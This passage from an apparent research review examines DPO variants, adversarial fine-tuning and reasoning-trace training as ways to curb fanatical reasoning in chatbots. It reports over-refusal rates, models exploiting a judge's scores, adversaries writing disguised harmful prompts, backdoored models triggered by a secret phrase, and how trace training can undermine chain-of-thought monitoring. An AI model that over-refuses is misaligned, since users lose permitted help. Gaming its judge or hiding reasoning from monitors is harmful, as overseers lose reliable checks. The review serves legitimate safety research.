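In their explanation, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A DPO update on two one-token answers pushes the output along the difference between the two answers' lists. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so subtracting one list from the other removes much of that shared meaning, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Hidden embeddings are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. If *H*⁺ and *H*⁻ are the sums of these embeddings over the chosen and rejected answers, the score is *H*⁺ · *H*⁻ − *H*⁺ · *H*⁺, where the dot means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. They trained models on 512-pair groups with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability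 of the chosen answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose.

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make two chat models refuse harmful requests, most of which they already refused. Each model wrote two answers to every request in a set, and a judge model labelled the answers, with refusals counted as better. For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals, so a separate reward model picked the better one. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%.

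### The problem with closely matched pairs

Developers match the answers in a pair so that the model has few irrelevant differences to learn, which is why D'Oosterlinck and colleagues create one answer by revising the other. Razin and colleagues instead recommend clearly distinct answers. Both groups can be right because they measure similarity differently. In Razin and colleagues' tests, the CHES score predicted displacement, but the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not. Two answers of equal length with the same conclusion could still have very different representations inside the model if one of them calls for killing landowners. Nobody has measured this for balanced and fanatical answers, but a developer could compute the scores in one pass through the data before training.

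In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on groups of 5,000 pairs. Results got worse as the gap between the two answers' quality ratings narrowed. Pairs with wide rating gaps also tended to have answers with more similar embeddings, so two answers can be similar in content and still differ clearly in quality.

Pairs of two balanced answers are probably riskier than pairs of one balanced and one fanatical answer. If a developer sampled two answers from an ordinary chatbot and had a judge pick the more balanced one, most pairs would contain two balanced answers, much like the pairs of two refusals that backfired. The "ties" that Moya and colleagues add to remove stylistic shortcuts also contain two equally good answers, so the developer would need to check them for displacement too.

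D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results suggest that closely matched pairs need a suitable loss. On the same revised pairs, APO-zero raised the average score on their main test, whereas APO-down, which lowers the probability of both answers, reduced it by 5.22 points. DPO raised the probability of the chosen answers at first but later lowered it, and the average score fell by 1.68 points. The three losses ranked in the same order on a later edition of the test, although DPO raised the average score there by 2.77 points.

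### Where the lost probability goes

The probability that the two answers lose goes to other text, and much of it seems to go to the text that was already most likely under the model. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it grows stronger when training keeps lowering the probability of an answer that is already improbable. *MaPPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which every response except the most probable one loses probability.

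Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small model that they trained on human preferences about chatbot answers. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 11.90, that of the rejected answers by 26.35, and that of unrelated answers by 27.55. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85. The training still looked successful by the usual measure, the margin between chosen and rejected answers, which widened by 14.45.

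For fanaticism, the result would depend on what the model tends to write when it writes neither answer in the pair. Asked an ordinary question about land reform, a chatbot would probably fall back on a standard reply, perhaps an empty survey of both sides, which would be fence-sitting rather than balanced reasoning. The prompt in the worked example is more dangerous because the reference model is already likely to produce fanatical text there. Lowering the probability of one tirade against landowners could make a differently worded one more likely. These are inferences, since no one has tracked displacement on such pairs.

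The chosen answer's probability can fall a lot without doing much harm. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Im and colleagues found that most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 during DPO, but the token that fell most in each answer typically dropped by about 10. So one unusual word can account for most of an answer's decline, while the model remains about as likely to make the same argument in other words. Im and colleagues think this is why DPO often improves a model's answers while making the chosen ones less likely.

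### Changing the loss

Researchers have proposed many other losses, and the table applies some of them to two cases of the worked example. In the first case, the balanced answer becomes more likely (*r*⁺ = 0.2, *r*⁻ = −1.5). In the second, both answers become less likely (*r*⁺ = −0.4, *r*⁻ = −2.1). Lower values are better, but only values in the same row are comparable.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Start | Balanced answer rises | Both answers fall |
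|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻) | 0.693 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| DPO with an SFT term | DPO loss − λ log π⁺ | 1.893 | 1.348 | 1.408 |
| DPO-Positive (DPOP) | −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻ − λ max(0, −*r*⁺)) | 0.693 | 0.168 | 0.854 |
| APO-zero | −σ(*r*⁺) + σ(*r*⁻) | 0 | −0.367 | −0.292 |
| IPO | (*r*⁺ − *r*⁻ − 1)² | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| SimPO | −log σ(β(*a*⁺ − *a*⁻ − γ)) | 0.798 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
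| Balanced Preference Optimization | −log σ(min(*r*⁺, −α*r*⁻)) | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.913 |

An SFT term directly rewards the model for making the chosen answer more probable. In the table, π⁺ is that answer's probability, and the SFT term has a weight, λ, of 0.01. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes SLiC-HF, a 2023 method that combined a ranking loss with a term of this kind before the problem had a name. DPOP adds a penalty only if the chosen answer's probability falls below its reference value. With λ set to 5, DPOP's loss is higher when both answers' probabilities fall than it was before training.

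Anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of methods that includes APO-zero and APO-down, specifies whether each answer should become more or less likely. APO-down suits a model whose own answers are already better than the chosen ones, and it worked best when D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used a dataset written mostly by weaker models. The choice of variant would matter in training against fanaticism if a developer trained a strong model on merely competent balanced answers from a small one, because making those answers more likely could worsen the strong model's writing.

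Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the margin, here 1. Once the margin passes the target, the loss rises again, so pushing the rejected answer further down no longer reduces the loss. This limits how far both answers can fall, but the loss still depends only on their difference.

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and compares the answers' average log-probabilities per token, *a*⁺ and *a*⁻. This removes the advantage that short answers have when log-probabilities are summed. The table uses a required lead, γ, of zero, a β of 2 and answers of 100 tokens each. SimPO also gives the same value whether the balanced answer's probability rises or both answers' probabilities fall, so it does not directly protect against displacement.

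Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced Balanced Preference Optimization in *BPO*, where "balanced" refers to the two halves of the loss, not to balanced reasoning. They argue that making an answer less likely is easy, because any other text can take its place, while making a specific answer more likely is hard. Their loss therefore uses the smaller of the chosen answer's gain and α times the rejected answer's fall, with α set to 0.3 in the table. If the chosen answer has become less likely, lowering the rejected one further cannot make up for it.

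### Which remedies work

Several of these losses keep chosen answers from becoming much less likely. In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment with Pythia-410M, IPO reduced the fall in the chosen answers' log-probability from 11.9 to 1.0. Cal-DPO, which ties implicit rewards to fixed targets, turned the fall into a rise of 1.0. Their own method, which weakens the push on rejected answers that are already very unlikely, produced a rise of 1.2 to 1.3. With extra SFT before DPO, the log-probability still fell by 12.2.

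Protecting the chosen answers does not always improve a model's own answers. Pang et al. and Im et al. tested several methods on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, corrected for answer length. The studies used different starting models and judges, so the columns cannot be compared with each other.

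| Method | Pang and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | Im and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7 | 18.8 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 21.7 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| DPOP | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| IPO | 5.9 | not tested |
| SimPO | 6.8 | 26.7 |
| MixDPO (Pang and colleagues) | 14.4 | not tested |
| N-DPO (Im and colleagues) | not tested | 25.0 |

The SFT term did badly in both studies, which used the same dataset. Pang and colleagues found that SFT on the chosen answers alone also gave poor results, and they suggest that these answers were good enough for comparisons but not for imitation. In Razin and colleagues' safety test, however, an SFT term did prevent the drop in refusals. An SFT term might therefore suit a small set of excellent balanced answers better than a large set of mediocre ones, though no one has tested this on fanaticism.

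In each study, the researchers' own method beat DPO. MixDPO uses DPO on pairs with a clear difference in quality, then SFT on the chosen answers from pairs where the difference is unclear. However, it scored lower than DPO on another test, Arena-Hard (16.6% against 20.4%). N-DPO adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two answers changes. It also raised Llama's average score on seven knowledge and reasoning tests by 3.04 points, while DPO lowered it by 3.25.

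The evidence for Balanced Preference Optimization comes from mathematics. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and its average score over five tests reached 46.7%, compared with 44.9% for DPOP, 43.1% for IPO and 41.0% for DPO. They also claim a gain of 11.7 points over DPO on this model, but their results table shows this is the gain over the untrained model. Mathematical problems usually have one correct answer, so raising the probability of a correct solution is clearly desirable. Making one particular wording more likely matters less for a question about land reform, which has many good balanced answers.

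Filtering the data can work at least as well as changing the loss. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO increased the models' refusal rate by more than it did with an added SFT term. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate. On Pang and colleagues' general chat data, however, filtering by CHES score did slightly worse than using every pair. Filtering seems most useful when many pairs contain two answers of the same kind.

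Shorter training also helps. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts and compared its summaries with those it had written before training. The DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, but only 34.7% after four. Of the chosen answers that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in every later pass. The researchers also tested their loss, SquaredPO, which pulls the model back towards the reference model more strongly as an answer's probability falls. The SquaredPO model won 51.0% of comparisons after four passes. Its chosen answers still became less likely, but by a smaller amount than with DPO.

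Displacement remains an open problem, and in September 2026 *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still described it as a critical issue for DPO and similar methods. None of these experiments used pairs of balanced and fanatical reasoning, and a high score for helpfulness or mathematics does not show how a loss affects a model's values. PPO, DPO and SimPO can affect those values differently. Anyone trying the proposal should therefore record more than the margin during training, such as the separate log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, and those of new fanatical answers and fence-sitting replies that the model never trained on. If the new fanatical answers became more likely while the loss fell, the training would be making the problem worse.

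## How adversarial fine-tuning finds harder examples

A fixed set of preference pairs covers only the failures its writers thought of. In adversarial fine-tuning, developers search for new failures after each round of training, because the improved model will fail in different cases. Althaus and colleagues cite O'Neill, Miller and colleagues' *Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2023) for this technique.

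### Training a judge on prompts that fool it

O'Neill and colleagues wanted a model that could distinguish problematic prompts, which a chatbot should not answer, from merely contentious ones. One problematic prompt asked for a list of pirated film sites "so I can avoid them". An acceptable one asked why genetic engineering might benefit developing countries. Their loop has four steps:

1. An adversary, GPT-3.5, writes a problematic prompt designed to look harmless. Its instructions include earlier prompts that fooled the judge.
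2. A judge model, a small OpenAI model called ada, classifies the new prompt.
3. A person supplies the correct label.
4. After 50 prompts, the researchers fine-tune the judge on all the labelled prompts, including those it got wrong, and start another round.

Let *H*ᵢ be 1 if the person calls prompt *i* problematic and 0 if not, and let *C*ᵢ be the probability that the judge gives to "problematic". The adversary's objective is to maximise the share of a round's *N* prompts that are problematic but get past the judge:

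*L*_A = (1/*N*) × (number of prompts with *H*ᵢ = 1 that the judge labels 0)

The judge's objective is to minimise the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the human labels:

*L*_J = −(1/*N*) × Σ [*H*ᵢ log *C*ᵢ + (1 − *H*ᵢ) log(1 − *C*ᵢ)]

This is the standard formula. The paper prints log *C*ᵢ in both terms, presumably by mistake, since a judge could then minimise the loss by calling every prompt problematic. If the judge gives a problematic prompt a 90% probability of being problematic, the loss is 0.11. At 10%, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes affect training most.

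O'Neill and colleagues started with 150 prompts, half of them problematic. Fine-tuning on these raised ada's accuracy on a separate test set from 44% to 80%. Five adversarial rounds of 50 prompts each then raised it to 94.4%, 95.2%, 95.5%, 97.5% and finally 98.1%, while GPT-4, without this training, scored 85%. Most of the gain from these rounds came in the first. They did not compare that round with one using 50 ordinary prompts, so the extra data may have mattered more than the adversary.

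The exact figures are also doubtful. The paper reports a test set of 100, but getting a whole number of 100 answers right can't give a score of 98.1%, or the 83.5% reported for GPT-3.5. The test set may have been a different size, or the figures may be averages. According to the abstract, the problematic test prompts were ones GPT-4 had not detected, which would make the comparison with GPT-4 unfair.

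The most important limitation for the proposal is that the researchers fine-tuned only the judge, which learned to classify prompts and wrote no answers. They did not measure whether a chatbot's answers improved. The study therefore supports teaching a model to recognise problematic text, but it does not show that a model trained this way would itself reason better.

A good judge would still be useful for labelling answers. Some of what ada learned also carried over to detecting toxic comments. After further training on 5,000 online comments, the ada judge identified toxic ones with 88% accuracy, compared with 82% for an ada model trained only on the comments.

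### Training a model against its own toxic answers

In *Adversarial DPO*, Kim and Lee (2024) trained the model that writes the answers. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on ordinary conversations and about 8,000 toxic ones, each marked with a special tag, so the model learned to write toxic replies when the tag was present. For each new conversation, it then wrote two ordinary replies and a toxic one, and a larger Llama model chose the better of the two ordinary replies.

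Adversarial DPO adds a second margin to the usual DPO one. If *y*ᵗ is the toxic answer and π_tox is a frozen copy of the model with the tag switched on, the extra margin is:

γ log[π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π_tox(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − γ log[π(*y*ᵗ | *x*) / π_tox(*y*ᵗ | *x*)]

With Kim and Lee's best settings, β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, each update pushes the chosen answer up with a relative weight of 0.5, the rejected one down with 0.3 and the toxic one down with 0.2. The upward weight equals the two downward weights combined, so all three answers could still become less likely together, as they can in ordinary DPO.

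The table compares three versions of the model on ordinary conversations and on conversations in which people had tried to provoke toxic replies. GPT-4 judged the replies, and the figures are percentages.

| Training | Toxic, provoked | Evasive, provoked | Evasive, ordinary | Coherent, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with tagged toxic data | 13.3 | 31.7 | 2.2 | 98.5 |
| DPO from that model | 0.2 | 41.5 | 10.9 | 87.7 |
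| Adversarial DPO from that model | 1.2 | 33.9 | 2.7 | 98.0 |

Ordinary DPO removed slightly more toxicity, but its model produced evasive replies more often, even in harmless conversations. Kim and Lee suggest that an evasive reply is a safe compromise when it is unclear why one answer is better, and that the toxic examples make the reason clearer. If so, explicitly fanatical rejected answers might make a model less likely to avoid taking a position. But the comparison is weak evidence because each method had only one training run, and the settings differed.

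This method is adversarial in that the model generates its own bad answers, which would be useful to a developer whose chatbot rarely writes fanatical ones. It does not search for new prompts that cause failures. Kim and Lee warn that the fine-tuned model could be misused, or could accidentally become toxic without the tag. A tag for fanaticism would carry the same risks.

### Searching inside the model

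A model can also fail on prompts that no adversary happens to write. Latent adversarial training looks for failures by altering the numbers in the model's internal representations of a prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, alternate between two steps. They calculate a small change, δ, to those numbers that makes a harmful answer *y*⁻ as likely as possible. Then they hold δ in place and train the model to give the harmless answer *y*⁺ anyway:

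- Find δ: minimise −log π(*y*⁻ | *x*, δ), with the size of δ at most ε.
- Train the model: minimise −log π(*y*⁺ | *x*, δ).

The limit ε matters because a large enough change could make the model write almost anything. The basic form of adversarial fine-tuning needs the same kind of paired data as the proposal.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried six ways of getting harmful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The most effective worked 48.8% of the time on the original model. Ordinary refusal training lowered the highest success rate to 14.3%, and adding both latent adversarial training and a similar method that alters the model's input representations lowered it to 6.8%. The combination took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, and the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

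They also combined the method with DPO. They searched for changes that reduce the DPO loss when the labels are swapped, then trained with the correct labels. They tested this on five models that other researchers had trained to act harmfully whenever a prompt contained a secret phrase. The new training did not use the phrase. With the phrase present, one model's harmlessness score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with DPO alone and to 2.7 with the combined method. Fanatical reasoning that appears only under unusual prompts would pose a similar problem, so this may be the most promising way to combine the proposal's two techniques, though nobody has tried it on fanaticism.

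The main drawback may be excessive refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their Llama model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with harmless questions that sound dangerous, and found that the share answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that refused political questions as often as Llama-3.1-8B refused these would be useless for discussing politics.

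In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) replaced the harmful requests with 66 statements from personality tests. They trained Qwen3-8B to disagree with statements such as "I insult people", even while changes to its internal representations pushed it to agree. Training took minutes on one GPU. The model then gave almost no harmful answers on a standard safety test, although it had never trained on harmful requests. It refused 66% of harmless prompts that looked toxic, compared with 53% for the original model and 99% after standard latent adversarial training.

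This is the closest of these experiments to training on traits, and a developer could try it with statements like "Our leader cannot be wrong". It is unclear why it works, because training with reversed or shuffled labels also eventually made harmful answers rare, though it reduced the model's general ability much more. Some of the effect must therefore come from something other than the traits. Merzouk and colleagues measured refusals and general ability, but not whether the model became kinder or more conscientious in conversation.

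### Attackers and defenders that learn together

In O'Neill and colleagues' loop, the adversary learned only from examples in its instructions. More recent methods also train the adversary. In Liu and colleagues' Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles. It rewrites a harmful or harmless request as the attacker, trying to mislead the defender, and then answers as the defender. A separate judge model checks whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused. The defender gets a reward for safe answers and for refusing only when it should, and the attacker gets the opposite reward. Half of the starting requests are harmless, so a defender that refused everything would do badly.

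Self-RedTeam reduced Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers to a set of disguised requests from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training on fixed attacks reduced it only to 50.5%. The share of disguised harmless requests that the model answered fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.9%. The basic version of self-play took 44–48% longer than training on fixed attacks.

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. Once an attacker finds a tactic that works against a fixed defender, training does little to push it toward others.

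*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) uses separate models for the attacker and defender and can train both with DPO, which makes its method, AdvGame, particularly relevant to the proposal. The attacker writes two versions of a request, and the defender writes two answers to each. A judge picks the better answer in each pair, which gives the defender its preference pairs, and then picks the more successful attack. The attacker has to get a helpful answer to a harmful request or a deflection of a harmless one. If its goal were simply the opposite of the defender's, it could win by making the defender write gibberish.

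Paulus and colleagues compared the two methods on disguised requests. The figures are percentages.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful answers | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests answered | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 69.6 | 100.0 | 58.6 | 98.8 |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1 | 98.4 | 11.5 | 72.8 |
| AdvGame with DPO | 8.5 | 94.4 | 6.4 | 69.9 |

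AdvGame made both models much safer, but Llama refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Self-RedTeam did little better in this comparison, although Liu and colleagues' own version of the Llama model answered 93.6% of disguised harmless requests. Over-refusal seems to depend heavily on the details of training.

When Paulus and colleagues stopped the Qwen attacker from learning better attacks, harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. When the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two, they rose to 30.8%, even though the scores during training looked better. Paulus and colleagues think the models had learned to exploit the judge's scores. This is a reason to use comparisons when judging balance, which is also hard to score.

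Researchers disagree about whether one model should play both attacker and defender. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue that the two roles' opposing goals pull the same parameters in different directions, and they train two models in turn. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is an unsafe defender. AdvGame gets better results than Self-RedTeam, which fits these arguments, but the two methods also differ in their judges and rewards. Separate models seem safer for training against fanaticism, because a shared model would have to practise provoking the reasoning it should avoid.

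### A test on political summaries

*Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues, August 2026) applied DPO to political text under prompts designed to introduce bias. The study used transcripts of 100 C-SPAN archive videos of US Congress proceedings. Five models summarised each transcript in 100 words, with either a neutral prompt or one full of liberal or conservative language. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, scored the summaries' political neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased).

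The researchers compared DPO with a prompt that told the model to list the arguments on both sides and ignore the requested slant.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Biased prompt | Biased prompt, with added instructions | Biased prompt, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.66 | 1.20 | 4.57 | 4.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.60 | 1.66 | 4.30 | 4.08 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.64 | 2.46 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.85 | 1.56 | 3.20 | 4.08 |
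| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.47 | 1.70 | 4.86 | 3.08 |
| Average | 4.24 | 1.72 | 4.16 | 3.98 |

The averages here come from the five scores in each column. The paper reports an average of 2.14 under biased prompts, which does not match its own table.

DPO made every model much more neutral without extra instructions at the time of use. It worked better than adding instructions for two models and worse for three, so the study gives little reason to prefer training to prompting. Panchagnula and colleagues also wrote stronger prompts that told the models to disregard their instructions, but they did not test DPO on those prompts. Instead, they had the models criticise and rewrite their own summaries, which raised the average score to about 4.5.

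The paper does not explain how the researchers built the preference pairs, so it is hard to know what DPO taught the models. The researchers also fixed the biased prompts in advance and did not search for new ones. Neutrality in a summary is easier to define than balance in an argument, because a good summary of a debate takes no side, while a balanced answer about torture or land reform may need to take one.

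### Applying the loop to fanatical reasoning

No one has run an adversarial loop on fanatical reasoning, but these studies suggest how one might work:

1. Developers write a starting set of balanced and fanatical answers from many ideologies. People who did not write that set prepare a separate test.
2. An adversary writes prompts intended to draw fanatical reasoning from the current model. It also writes harmless prompts that deserve a firm answer, and tries to make the model refuse or hedge. Some prompts come in matched versions from opposing sides, like those that Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) use to train models for political consistency in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*.
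3. The current model answers each prompt several times.
4. A judge compares the answers and marks each of the three fanatical traits, as well as fence-sitting. People check a sample, and developers retrain the judge on its mistakes, as O'Neill and colleagues did.
5. Developers pair fanatical answers with balanced ones and train the model with DPO. They also include some pairs in which a firm, balanced answer beats an evasive one. They leave out pairs of two similar balanced answers, which could cause likelihood displacement.
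6. Developers run the separate test, show the adversary which prompts succeeded, and begin again.

The adversary might find only crude extremism. A judge can easily spot a call to murder landowners, so the adversary would reliably earn a reward for prompts that produce one. It might earn nothing for a prompt that produces a calm policy memo treating a party's doctrine as beyond question, because the memo could pass as balanced. O'Neill and colleagues' adversary tended to repeat the kinds of prompt that had worked before. Developers could reward new kinds of failure, or set quotas for each trait, ideology and tone, but quotas would cover only the types of fanaticism they already knew about.

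The judge's errors would also spread to the other models. If it rated vague answers as balanced, the model being trained would learn to be vague, and the adversary would not be rewarded for exposing the problem. The number of recorded failures could then fall each round while the answers got worse. Probably only human readers outside the loop, or a judge not used in training, would catch this.

Adversaries would sometimes elicit answers that sound fanatical but are legitimate. A novelist may want a convincing speech by a fanatic, and a history student may ask how Nazis justified their crimes. If developers labeled every such answer as fanatical, the model would lose the knowledge of extremism that Althaus and colleagues want it to keep. Developers would have to distinguish reasoning that the model presents as its own from reasoning it portrays or explains, and skilled adversaries would concentrate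 on prompts where the two are hard to tell apart.

Finally, if the chatbot rarely reasons fanatically, the adversary would have few successes to learn from, and the loop might find too little to train on. Developers could then use Kim and Lee's tagged answers or changes to the model's internal representations to produce failures artificially, but these failures might differ from the ones real users would encounter. The adversary would also need careful handling, since successful training would make it good at writing prompts that draw out fanatical propaganda, including from other companies' models.

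## Training on the reasoning or on the answer

The "reasoning" in Althaus and colleagues' pairs could be either an argument addressed to the user, like the one in the worked pair on land reform, or the reasoning trace. A final answer can also give a conclusion without reasons.

### What each kind of pair rewards

Training on pairs of arguments rewards the way a model justifies itself to a reader, so its replies should more often mention counter-evidence and accept legal limits. The loss does not cover the reasoning trace, where the model could still call landowners parasites.

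Training on pairs of reasoning traces rewards how the reasoning is worded. The pairs can contrast fanatical and balanced reasoning that reaches the same conclusion, which is close to what the proposal describes, but this training doesn't guarantee that the model's answer depends on its reasoning.

If the paired examples contain only conclusions, training rewards only the position taken. Training a model to prefer "Yes, with compensation" over "Yes, and shoot anyone who resists" would teach it to reject violence. Dogmatic certainty is hard to see in a one-line answer, so these pairs are the least suited to the proposal.

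Developers can also train on a trace *z* and the answer *y* that follows it as one text. The implicit reward in DPO is then a sum of two parts:

*r* = β log[π(*z* | *x*) / π_ref(*z* | *x*)] + β log[π(*y* | *x*, *z*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*, *z*)]

The loss depends only on the total, and the trace is usually much longer than the answer. If a trace has 2,000 tokens and an answer has 100, shifting each trace token's log-probability by 0.01 changes the total as much as shifting each answer token's by 0.2. Training could therefore widen the margin mostly by changing the trace, with little effect on the answer.

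Dropping the first part of the sum trains only the answer. If both answers in a pair follow the same fanatical trace, this teaches the model to write a balanced answer after fanatical reasoning. Its answers would improve, but its traces would become a worse guide to them.

### The case for including the reasoning

A model trained only on answers might learn to refuse or moderate its tone whenever certain words appear, without learning what is wrong with the reasoning. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, looked for this weakness in safety training. For each attention head, a part of the model that carries information between tokens, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the head's output whether a common-sense question had been given a right or a wrong answer. In the model's first 11 layers, they then switched off the 10% of heads whose classifiers were most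 accurate.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy before (%) | Reasoning accuracy after (%) | Safe answers before (%) | Safe answers after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 41.4 | 23.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.7 | 33.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.3 | 32.8 | 97.0 | 98.2 |

Reasoning became much worse, but safety barely changed. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models refuse by recognising surface patterns. The results fit that conclusion, but the test was easy. Most of the harmful prompts were blatant and the harmless ones were ordinary factual questions, so the test doesn't show how models handle cases that require thought. The classifiers in those early layers also performed close to chance, so the heads may have mattered for something more general than reasoning.

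To teach models why a request is harmful, the researchers built a dataset of 4,000 safety examples and 16,000 general ones. They gave GPT-4o each question with its finished answer and asked for a first-person reasoning trace leading from the question to the answer. The traces therefore justify answers that already existed. Even so, SFT on the examples with traces made models much safer than SFT on the same examples without them.

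In about 15% of the outputs that were still unsafe, the reasoning and the answer did not match. Either sound reasoning led to an unsafe answer, or unsound reasoning led to a safe one. Ordinary DPO handles such cases poorly because it gives the whole output one label.

Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) treats the two parts separately. The model writes several outputs for each harmful prompt, and a judge model scores the harmfulness of the trace, the answer and the whole. Two outputs become a pair if their overall scores differ by enough. If *d*_trace is the chosen trace's score minus the rejected trace's, and *d*_answer is the same difference for the answers, then:

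*w*_trace = *d*_trace / (*d*_trace + *d*_answer)

*w*_answer = *d*_answer / (*d*_trace + *d*_answer)

loss = *w*_trace × (DPO loss on the trace) + *w*_answer × (DPO loss on the answer)

Suppose the chosen trace scores 2 for harmfulness and the rejected trace scores 8, while the chosen answer scores 1 and the rejected answer 3. The differences are −6 for the traces and −2 for the answers. The traces differ more, so the trace gets most of the correction, with a weight of 0.75 against 0.25 for the answer.

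As printed, the formula gives a negative weight in some of the mismatched cases that motivated it. If the chosen output has the better answer by 6 points but the worse trace by 2, the weights are 1.5 for the answer and −0.5 for the trace. The negative weight correctly favours the rejected output's trace, but that term of the loss has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing in that direction indefinitely. Anyone using the method on fanaticism would need to cap the weights or discard such pairs.

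The next table gives the percentage of harmful requests that drew harmful answers, averaged over a plain version and 20 reworded ones.

| Model | SFT without traces | SFT with traces | DPO without traces | AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0 | 7.6 | 9.1 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3 | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 0.9 |

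The first two columns are the best evidence for including reasoning, because they differ only in the traces. The last two are harder to compare, because the DPO models started from SFT without traces and used different preference data. In a fairer test on Llama-3.1-8B, where both methods used the same pairs, AW-DPO was still safer and scored higher on general knowledge. But in three of the four models, ordinary DPO did slightly better on requests reworded with persuasion techniques, which are the rewordings closest to political argument.

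The models also stayed safe when Hu and colleagues added a marker that made them skip the trace, so their safe answers did not depend on writing out their reasoning first. Training on traces may have changed how the models process a request internally, or given them more practice at recognising harmful requests.

### How much the trace affects the answer

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that whether a model will refuse is often settled before it writes any visible reasoning. They trained a classifier on the internal representation of the first reasoning token in four open models. It predicted whether the model would eventually refuse or comply with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The token itself was almost no help in predicting the outcome.

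They also cut traces short and had the model write eight final answers from each fragment. If *q* is the share of refusals among those answers, 4*q*(1 − *q*) measures how unsettled the outcome still is, from 0 when all the answers agree to 1 when they split evenly. With only the first 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2, about the value when one answer in 20 differs from the rest. Traces often appeared to change direction later, but about 74% of these apparent changes came after the outcome was fixed.

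A trace can also steer an answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), researchers had four related models continue from the first 200 words of an unsafe model's reasoning, and their average safety score fell by 36.4%. Both results can hold if the opening of a trace strongly affects the answer and the rest of the trace usually follows from the opening. In pairs of fanatical and balanced traces, the first few sentences would then matter most. But a refusal is a yes-or-no decision, and an argument about land reform might stay undecided for longer.

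Training only on answers would not directly correct unsafe reasoning traces, which seem to be common. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites studies in which traces were safe less often than final answers and unsafe thoughts were the main cause of unsafe answers. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety classifiers, includes unsafe traces followed by safe answers.

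### The case against penalising traces

Developers read reasoning traces to find out what a model is doing, and training on the traces can make them unreliable for this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called such monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

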